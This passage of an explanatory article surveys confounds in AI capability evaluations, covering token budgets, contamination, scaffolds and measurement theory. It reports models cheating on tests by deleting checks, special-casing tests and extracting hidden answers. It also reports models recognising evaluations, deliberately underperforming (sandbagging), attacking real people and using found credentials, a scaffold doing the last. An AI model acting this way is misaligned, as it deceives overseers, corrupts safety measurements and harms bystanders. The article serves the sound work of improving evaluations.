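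Agents have much larger token budgets, partly because the scaffold sends the conversation back to the model at every step. Providers store this repeated text and charge less for it, and evaluators count it in different ways. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts stored text in full. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts it at a tenth of the rate for new input, and counts the model's output double. Suppose an agent uses 10 million tokens of stored input, 0.5 million of new input and 0.25 million of output. The total is 10.75 million tokens by the first method and 2 million by the second, so two budgets of "5 million tokens" can allow very different amounts of use.

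### How scores rise with the token budget

Researchers at UK AISI gave models far larger compute budgets than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much six leading models gained on average beyond the highest budget evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
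| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Budgets still matter on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the highest budgets in common use. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the usual range for Terminal-Bench, would have missed it.

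Extra tokens also let the models make more guesses. They could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as solved if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it was not. Most users could not tell a model which of its answers to an expert question was correct, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. The gain on FrontierMath is also uncertain, because the test used only 12 problems.

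On hacking tasks, UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. If B is the budget, then

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂ B,

where b is the gain per doubling. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at 5.4 points each. The pattern can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, but it was still visible at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose above 10 million.

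Models run out of budget on long tasks first, so a small budget particularly lowers estimates of their time horizon. In UK AISI's estimates for hacking tasks, which use a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%, the horizon for the leading models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, and the estimated trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Testing every model with the same small budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is. However, a larger budget does not make a big difference on every kind of task. When METR gave Claude Code a larger token budget, the result barely changed.

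### When the budget belongs to the question

A test with a small token budget can understate a model's ability to carry out a dangerous cyberattack, because a determined attacker would not stop at the evaluator's limit. AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as it gets more tokens. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

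A company that wants to automate routine work has a different question, because an agent that eventually succeeds may cost too much. The security company Irregular, which worked with UK AISI on the hacking tests, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts and always spends its full budget:

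| Budget per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $40 |
| $5 | 5 | $20 |
| $12 | 6 | $40 |

The company would choose the $5 budget. AISI suggests that evaluators could also measure capability at the budget with the lowest cost per success. But in this example they would miss the sixth success, which could matter a great deal if the task were a cyberattack.

Some tests are meant to measure speed. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures how quickly agents operate a computer. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to build a model from a table of data, because producing a quick first version and improving it over time are different abilities. Removing the time limit from such tests would remove what the evaluator wants to measure. A slow server can still be a confound, unless the evaluator wants to know how fast the agent is with that provider.

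## What if the model has seen the test, cheats on it or recognises it?

Two models' scores on a test may not be comparable even if the prompt, scaffold, scorer and budget are the same. One model may have seen the answers in training, exploited a flaw in the scorer, or behaved differently because it recognised the test. Keeping the set-up the same does not remove these confounds, because they depend on what each model has learned and how it behaves during the test.

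### How test answers get into training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Many benchmarks are public, and people copy their questions and answers into code repositories, forums and study sites. If these copies end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model can recall an answer instead of working it out.

Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, but a model's output sometimes shows what was in it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have only been trained to continue text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in its input. It reproduced 96% of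 the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark with their official solutions, and copied a misspelling ("examble") from one of them. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9%.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting as wrong every question the model had recited. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last. The DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points.

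This correction is probably too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE recited 80.1% of the GSM8K problems, and the correction lowered its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of problems it did not recite, so it solved 86% of those (17.2/19.9), compared with 92% of the ones it recited. That 6-point gap is much smaller than the 74-point correction. But ERNIE may also have seen problems it did not recite, so the 86% may be inflated too.

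### Comparing old questions with new ones

A better check uses questions that the model cannot have seen. The evaluator gives it the old questions and then fresh or altered ones of equal difficulty. If q is the score the model would get on the old questions without having seen them, e is what it gains from having seen them, and d is what it loses because the new questions are harder, then

drop = (q + e) − (q − d) = e + d.

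The drop measures contamination only if d is zero.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats such a comparison with 89 coding tasks and modified versions of them from the MaxxBench benchmark. Each modified version has different requirements or starting code, and tests changed to match. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the modified ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, so Kimi leads on both versions. Nobody has shown that the modified tasks are equally difficult, so the drops of 15.8 and 13.3 points may be partly due to extra difficulty. If extra difficulty lowered both models' scores equally, it cancels out when we subtract one drop from the other, and Kimi gained 2.5 points more from familiarity than DeepSeek did.

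Rewording has the same problem. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) rewrote 100 MMLU questions to refer to their subject indirectly. The accuracy of six models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, fell by 7.0 points on average and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Indirect questions may simply be harder to understand. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that such comparisons must separate exposure from ordinary difficulty and sensitivity to the prompt.

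Comparing models that have seen a question with models that have not is no easier, because newer models tend to be both more capable and more likely to have seen it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) therefore compares each original question with a paraphrase of it, and reaches the conclusion in its title. One would expect rankings to stay much the same if most models have seen the same public tests, since they would all gain about the same amount. A model that has seen far more than its rivals, as ERNIE apparently had, could still rise in the rankings.

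More direct evidence comes from models that reproduce details that could only have come from the answer key. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Choirs have fairly standard ranges, so the match could be partly a good guess. But in earlier work that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the hidden rule. While solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro reproduced what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on one.

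### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can also look up the answer while it works. This can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model, as CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) pointed out in 2025 after searching its own logs. In hacking exercises from past competitions, GPT-5 downloaded other people's published solutions and submitted the hidden text it found there. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the bug fix. CAISI also found that it had left an answer in a configuration file on the test machine.

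In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on six sets of medical questions. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, came across the answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many exam-preparation sites have copied. The figure for MedXpertQA was 23 of 2,450.

The effect on a score is roughly the share of questions with leaked answers times the gain in accuracy on those questions. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 97.5% right when it had found the answer. It got 84.4% right when its search had turned up pages related to the benchmark but neither the question nor the answer. If the two groups of questions are equally hard, the leaks raised its score by

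0.243 × (97.5 − 84.4) = 3.2 points.

Web access raised the agent's score from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of that gain was legitimate. Wang and colleagues report that scores on questions from Humanity's Last Exam were inflated by up to 4 points, but this is less certain because they detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could account for at most 2 points.

Evaluators can block known sites, but Epoch AI notes that they have to keep updating the list because copies can turn up anywhere. Evaluators can also keep the answers off the test machine. Ding, Dai and colleagues' *WildClawBench* (2026) adds the answers and grading files to the agent's environment only after the agent has finished.

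### What private and generated tests do not prevent

A private test set keeps its questions off the web, so developers are much less likely to train on them by accident. The security company Gray Swan keeps its safety benchmarks private. But if a model runs on its developer's own service, the developer receives the questions when the evaluator runs the test. Epoch AI says this is a reason to prefer other providers for private benchmarks.

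Keeping a test private also doesn't stop a developer from training on similar questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes this from contamination, because the model has not seen the test itself. The training may teach a real skill, but it may also teach habits that work only on that type of question, and either would raise the score on a private test of the same type. Outsiders also can't inspect a private test for faults like those Berriche and colleagues found in public cybersecurity benchmarks.

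Another approach is to generate new questions for each test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checks such questions by removing part of each one and asking a model to fill it in. A model that has memorised the question should supply details that nobody could infer from the rest. Models did worse at this on the generated questions than on existing benchmarks, which suggests less contamination. They still guessed some of the missing answer options, perhaps because the generated options follow a pattern, which a model could also use to guess correct answers. Tests that regularly add new questions need constant maintenance, and their scores are comparable from month to month only if the difficulty stays the same.

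### When the model cheats

A model can also pass a test it has never seen by exploiting the way the test works. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Cheating makes the result overstate the model's ability because the scorer records a success at a task the model did not do. Cheating is easiest when the scorer checks only the form of the work, as ComtradeBench's did, but a scorer that checks the outcome can also have gaps.

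CAISI found examples of cheating in both hacking and programming tasks. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. It sent the server endless random data instead, which had the same effect, and the scorer marked the attempt as a pass. Keeping this version of the benchmark private had not prevented the cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests, which added one percentage point to its score. CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks, but failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

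Those were models from 2025 and earlier. Every model in AISI's 2026 analysis of hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Asking a model whether it had cheated was not a reliable way to find out. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and treats its automated counts as lower bounds.

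Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went public in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

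These percentages can't simply be subtracted from a model's scores on other benchmarks, because some cheating fails and the rate of cheating depends on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

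### How to count a run in which the model cheated

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 properly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the cheating runs count as passes, 50% if they count as failures and 62.5% (50/80) if they are left out. Without cheating, the agent might have solved some of those 20 tasks properly, so its real ability is somewhere between 50% and 70%. As with the faulty attempts in Starace's experiment, leaving out the cheating runs inflates the score if they were mostly on hard tasks.

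For time horizons, the choice can matter far more. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
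| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as passes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR normally uses the first method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this method puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. By the third, the model could do tasks that take an expert nearly seven working weeks. The estimate changes so much with the method because it depends on a few very long tasks. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of these tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide.

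METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because any cheating runs that METR missed would still count as passes.

### When the model recognises the test

Models increasingly mention that they may be in a test. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. In one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. The 1 or 2% and the 96% come from different tests,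 so the gap between them does not measure the increase.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it does not help the model solve a mathematics problem that is beyond it. A model that can either cheat or follow the rules may do one in a test and the other in ordinary use. Evaluators who measure behaviour want to know what the model does when nobody is testing it. If it recognises nearly every test, nearly all their data describe how it behaves when it knows it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

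A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how large the effect of recognising a test could be. It put models in an environment that tempted them to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognised a test just as clearly without the line, an evaluator would measure 7% for a model that might cheat about five times as often in use. The result covers only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

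A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to act differently in one. In its audit, Anthropic used each model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test influenced a choice. It flagged 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, but did not report how much the behaviour changed or whether it became better or worse.

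In a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of the test.

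Some evaluators have concluded that ordinary behaviour tests are no longer enough. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research did not expect to learn much about the alignment of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 without substantial further experiments, because the model recognised tests so often.

### Deliberate underperformance

Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem, but they depend on the model doing its best. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could fail on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions on its use. Apollo Research (2026) describes this behaviour, called sandbagging, as one of the risks that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluators to minimise.

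If a model can solve a share q of the tasks and deliberately fails a share s of those, its score is

q × (1 − s).

A model that can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately fails half of those scores 40%. This lowers the score, unlike contamination and successful cheating, which raise it. It is also more dangerous in a safety test, where a low score is reassuring. Repeated attempts will show which tasks the model can do if it fails them on purpose only some of the time. But if it always fails the same tasks, its score will stay low, as it would for a model that lacked the skill.

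A clean test can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Evaluators can look for other evidence in the model's written reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from such reasoning, and warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people cannot read.

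## Is the scaffold a confound or part of the capability?

Leaked answers distort a score whatever the evaluator wants to measure, but it is less clear whether a scaffold is a confound or part of the capability. Air pressure isn't part of temperature, so sealing a thermometer against it removes nothing the thermometer is meant to measure. A scaffold, however, does some of the agent's work. Every model would score zero on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks without one, so an evaluator can choose which scaffold to use but can't remove it entirely.

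Starace treats the scaffold as a confound because published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues point out that people read the same agent score as a fact about the model, as a sign of progress on the benchmark, or as a fact about the agent they might use. They consider only the last of these well defined, since the score came from one model working with one scaffold. Whether the scaffold is a confound therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

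### Three target quantities

In the notation S(m, h, j), for model m, scaffold h and scorer j, an evaluator may want to know:

- performance under one common scaffold, S(m, h₀, j), with the same h₀ for every model;
- the best performance anyone can elicit, which is the highest S(m, h, j) over all the scaffolds that the evaluator allows;
- performance of the product as deployed, S(m, hₘ, j), where hₘ is the scaffold that users get with the model.

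Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. Using the same software for every model removes one confound but can leave another. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers offer. An evaluator who used the standard interface for every model would have put MiniMax's model at a large disadvantage.

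The best performance anyone can elicit from a model matters most for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can use any scaffold. Measuring it requires limits on the scaffold, because one that contained the answers or called a stronger model could give any model a high score. The evaluator therefore has to state the budget and what help the scaffold may provide. Tuning the scaffold to the model is part of this measurement, but tuning some models' scaffolds more than others' confounds a comparison between them. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper, and less on the others.

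In a test of a deployed product, the company's tools, hidden instructions and safety filters are all part of what the evaluator is measuring. The confounds are conditions that users don't get, such as a larger token budget. Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page notes that some products adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't correct. These adjustments make it harder to compare models, but they are part of how the product works.

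| Condition | Common scaffold | Best performance | Deployed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and prompts tuned to one model | Confound | Part of the target | Part of the target if users get them |
| Safety filters | Confound | Confound | Part of the target |
| Slow servers | Confound | Confound | Part of the target |
| Leaked answers | Confound | Confound | Confound |

### Three scores for one model

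Claude Opus 4.6 has a score of each kind for the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Wizwand's *Agentic Coding on TerminalBench 2*, an unofficial list, gives these results from March 2026:

| Target quantity | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold | Terminus 2 | 62.9% |
| Deployed product | Claude Code | 58.0% |
| Best performance found | ForgeCode | 81.8% |

All three can be correct. A researcher comparing models would use the first, a company thinking of buying Claude Code the second, and someone worried about misuse the third. The 81.8% is legitimate only if the ForgeCode runs had no leaked answers or other outside help, and the list does not show whether anyone checked.

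Faulty tasks also affected these scores. Version 2.1 of the benchmark, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1%, the largest gain among the combinations compared. The 58.0% therefore understated how well the product did command-line work, even though it was the right kind of score for a buyer.

The choice of target quantity can also change which model ranks first. These scores are from the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. Each company's own scaffold is Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for Claude Fable 5.

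| Model | Terminus 2 | Company's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% |

Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points under the common scaffold, and GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points when each model uses its own. Neither lead is secure, because each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Even if the scores were exact, both rankings could be right.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose. If so, it makes little sense to ask which of Opus 4.6's three scores measures its real capability. Each score can still be an inaccurate measure of its own target, as the faulty tasks showed.

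### Is a good match between model and scaffold signal or error?

Rankings change with the scaffold partly because some models suit some scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, count this fit as signal when someone is choosing a complete system, and as error when someone is ranking models. They measure the reliability of a ranking as

reliability = signal variance/(signal variance + error variance),

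which is 1 if the ranking contains no error.

Suppose that models contribute a variance of 4 to the scores, scaffolds 1, the fit between model and scaffold 3, and the choice of tasks 0.5. Someone choosing a model and scaffold together can count the first three as signal, so the reliability is 8/8.5, or 0.94. If someone is ranking models under a single scaffold, only the models' variance of 4 is signal. The scaffold's general advantage drops out because every model gets it, but the fit counts as error, so the reliability is 4/7.5, or 0.53.

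Hardy and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30,000 agent runs from nine benchmarks. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a system even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

Some evidence suggests that the model's contribution can be separated from the scaffold's. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits each agent's ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into a model part and a scaffold part, using 112 model-scaffold combinations that cover 38 models. The model parts correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated only from runs under Terminus 2. This probably overstates how well the method works, because the Terminus 2 runs went into both estimates and each model had only about three scaffolds. A high correlation across 38 models of very different strength is also weak evidence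 that the method can correctly rank two leading models that are close together.

### Capability as a disposition

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that a capability is something other than a level of performance. They consider it a disposition, a stable property that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and its fragility can be measured by finding the force at which it breaks. In the same way, a model's capability is described by

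p(v | context, system),

the probability of a success v, given the features of the task and its setting (the context) and the properties of the system. An evaluator who wanted to measure it would take four steps:

1. Decide exactly which system to measure.
2. Propose features that make the task harder. For arithmetic, these might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying.
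3. Measure these features in every problem before the model attempts it.
4. Vary them and record how the success rate changes.

The result is a curve, and a benchmark average discards its shape. Suppose two models attempt equal numbers of problems with 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

| Steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 65% |
| 8 | 50% | 60% |
| 16 | 0% | 55% |

Both models average 62.5%, but A is reliable on short problems and useless on long ones, while B makes mistakes at every length and hardly gets worse as problems get longer. If the same models took a test where half of the problems had 16 steps and the rest were spread evenly, A would score 42% and B 60%.

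Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. Someone tests the tea with eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. Five respond, so the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". Hotter tea would usually get a higher figure, but it depends on which indicators happened to be available, and nobody could use it to predict how a ninth would respond.

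They also criticise statistical methods that estimate a model's ability and a task's difficulty together from a table of successes and failures. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model,

probability of success = exp(θ − b)/(1 + exp(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. A high b means only that many models failed the task, and it does not explain why. The estimates can also shift when other models join the table, although a model's capability can't depend on which others took the test. Hardy and colleagues use a more elaborate method of this family, and they advise recalculating reliability when the set of models changes.

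The obvious objection to the dispositional account is that nobody yet knows which features of the context matter. Voudouris and colleagues concede this for mathematics, hacking and deception, but reply that early thermometry also made progress with mistaken theories of heat, because researchers stated their assumptions and could correct them. That is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it gives an evaluator little to use today, and the arithmetic example they offer is a sketch without results.

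Agents make the problem harder, because the effect of a task feature can depend on the scaffold. A long task is harder if the scaffold manages the context badly, so an evaluator who found that success falls with length might be measuring how the scaffold handles context. METR's time horizon has roughly the form that Voudouris and colleagues want, since it relates success to an independent measure of difficulty, hours of human work, but it also depends on the scaffold and the budget.

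The criticism of averages is strongest when someone wants to predict performance on tasks that differ from the benchmark's. A company whose work resembles the benchmark's mix of questions can still learn a good deal from the average.

### Where the scaffold belongs in this account

Voudouris and colleagues compare a model inside a product to a fragile glass in a protective box, which makes the pair harder to break but leaves the glass as fragile as before. They think neither the glass nor the pair is always the right thing to measure, and that an evaluator can choose either as long as they say which. They also consider a model with tools to have different capabilities from the same model alone, which puts the tools inside the system. Elsewhere, they list the availability of tools as a possible part of the context. Both can be right, since a buyer can treat the scaffold as part of the system,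 and a researcher who wants to know about the model can treat it as context and vary it.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, varies the context in this way. It measures success on a step of a task with no help (natural capability), with the correct results of earlier steps (intrinsic capability), and with false results (resilience capability). Suppose a model has to calculate the growth between two figures in a chart. If it misreads the figures but calculates correctly when given the right ones, its natural capability at the calculation is low and its intrinsic capability is high. A scaffold that reads the chart for the model would move its score from the natural level towards the intrinsic one.

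*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability more strictly. A model has a capability only if its average success, over many questions and prompts, is well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or directly adjusting the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model would need more training. A skill that appeared with only one finely tuned prompt would not qualify as a capability under this definition, but it would still count towards the best performance anyone can elicit.

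### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a simple set-up and the best score it could achieve with better prompts, tools and settings. Nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers usually use the best published one instead.

In an early example, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They gave it a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. With the best public scaffold, it reached 62.2%.

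Not all of the 29-point gap is hidden ability. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the best scaffolds often used more computation and were tailored to the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying. That tailoring would not help a user with a different kind of problem.

A small gap can also mean that few people have tried to widen it. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench probably because researchers had put far less effort into that benchmark.

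### What published evaluations leave out

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how well published research represents current AI. They used a language model to identify 18,574 papers that tested named language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. Where possible, they compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured model strength on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150.

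The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication for those papers. Assuming a year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers tended to test weaker models than they could have, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

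This is a gap between different models, so it does not measure how much better the tested models could have done. Readers would need to know the settings to judge that, but only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every applicable setting. About a fifth of the papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how poor settings might add up. They start from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine reductions to reach 9.9%. Six of the reductions are estimates, and the other three also involve switching to an older model, so the calculation can't show how much of the loss comes from elicitation. They acknowledge that a newer model with better settings might still fail the tasks in these papers.

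### When a score is a lower bound

Because of the elicitation gap, evaluators often call a score a lower bound. If a model solves 60% of the tasks under one scaffold, its best achievable score is at least 60% and might be higher, since a better scaffold could turn some failures into successes. According to Starace, METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds too.

This reasoning applies only to the best performance. Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% under Terminus 2 but 58.0% under Claude Code, so the Terminus 2 score was not a lower bound for Claude Code. A company that treats a score from a well-tuned scaffold as the minimum it can expect from a product might be disappointed.

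A model's best score is a lower bound on its capability only if the successes are real and the model produced them. The bound fails if the scaffold did the task, as ComtradeBench's original scaffold did. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the trade records. Scaffolds with built-in knowledge of a benchmark are an intermediate case, since the model still has to fix the bug but doesn't have to work out how to approach it.

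Leaked answers also invalidate the lower bound, because they produce successes that the model could not repeat on a new problem. Scoring errors invalidate it only if they favour the model. The faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 seem to have lowered most scores, since most of the combinations its developers compared scored higher after the repairs. A score lowered by such faults is still a valid lower bound, but a less informative one.

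If an evaluator can put an upper limit on the number of false successes, the score still gives a lower bound on the model's capability, though a weaker one. Suppose an agent passes 82 of 100 tasks, and an inspection shows that at most 10 of the passes came from leaks, scoring errors or work done by the scaffold. At least 72 of the passes then came from the model itself.

Choosing the best of many results causes another error, even when every run is clean. Suppose ten scaffolds would each solve 60% of such tasks in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 64.6% by chance. Relatedly, Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model can fit the scaffold to the test. An evaluator can avoid both problems by rerunning the chosen scaffold on tasks that weren't used to choose or tune it.

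## How can a confound be isolated?

Evaluators who know what they want to measure can deal with an unwanted influence in five ways. They can design the test so that the influence cannot affect the score, hold the influence fixed, average over many settings of it, measure it and correct for it, or test every model at every setting in a full grid. Fixing, averaging and correcting can all mislead when the influence affects some models more than others, and only a full grid shows whether it does.

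### Removing the path by design

Sealing a thermometer closes the path by which air pressure reaches the liquid. Evaluators can also close some of the paths by which confounds affect AI test scores. An agent without internet access cannot look up the answers, and an agent that edits files directly cannot fail because of a wrong line number in a patch. Closing a path removes the confound's effect, so evaluators don't need to know how large it was or whether it was the same for every model.

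The evaluator still has to check that the path is closed. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) compared scaffolds on medical tasks, running every model on local machines. Before admitting each scaffold, they traced the network connections of one run. A scaffold named Moltis had found login details on the machine and used them to get its answers from a different model hosted elsewhere. Its score would have been attributed to the local model, so they excluded Moltis.

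Evaluators can check a scorer by giving it answers whose quality they already know. Zhang and colleagues, who found the faults in ComtradeBench, did this with the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models write correct requests to other software. For each of 400 entries, they submitted one correct request and four faulty ones. The scorer marked all 2,000 correctly.

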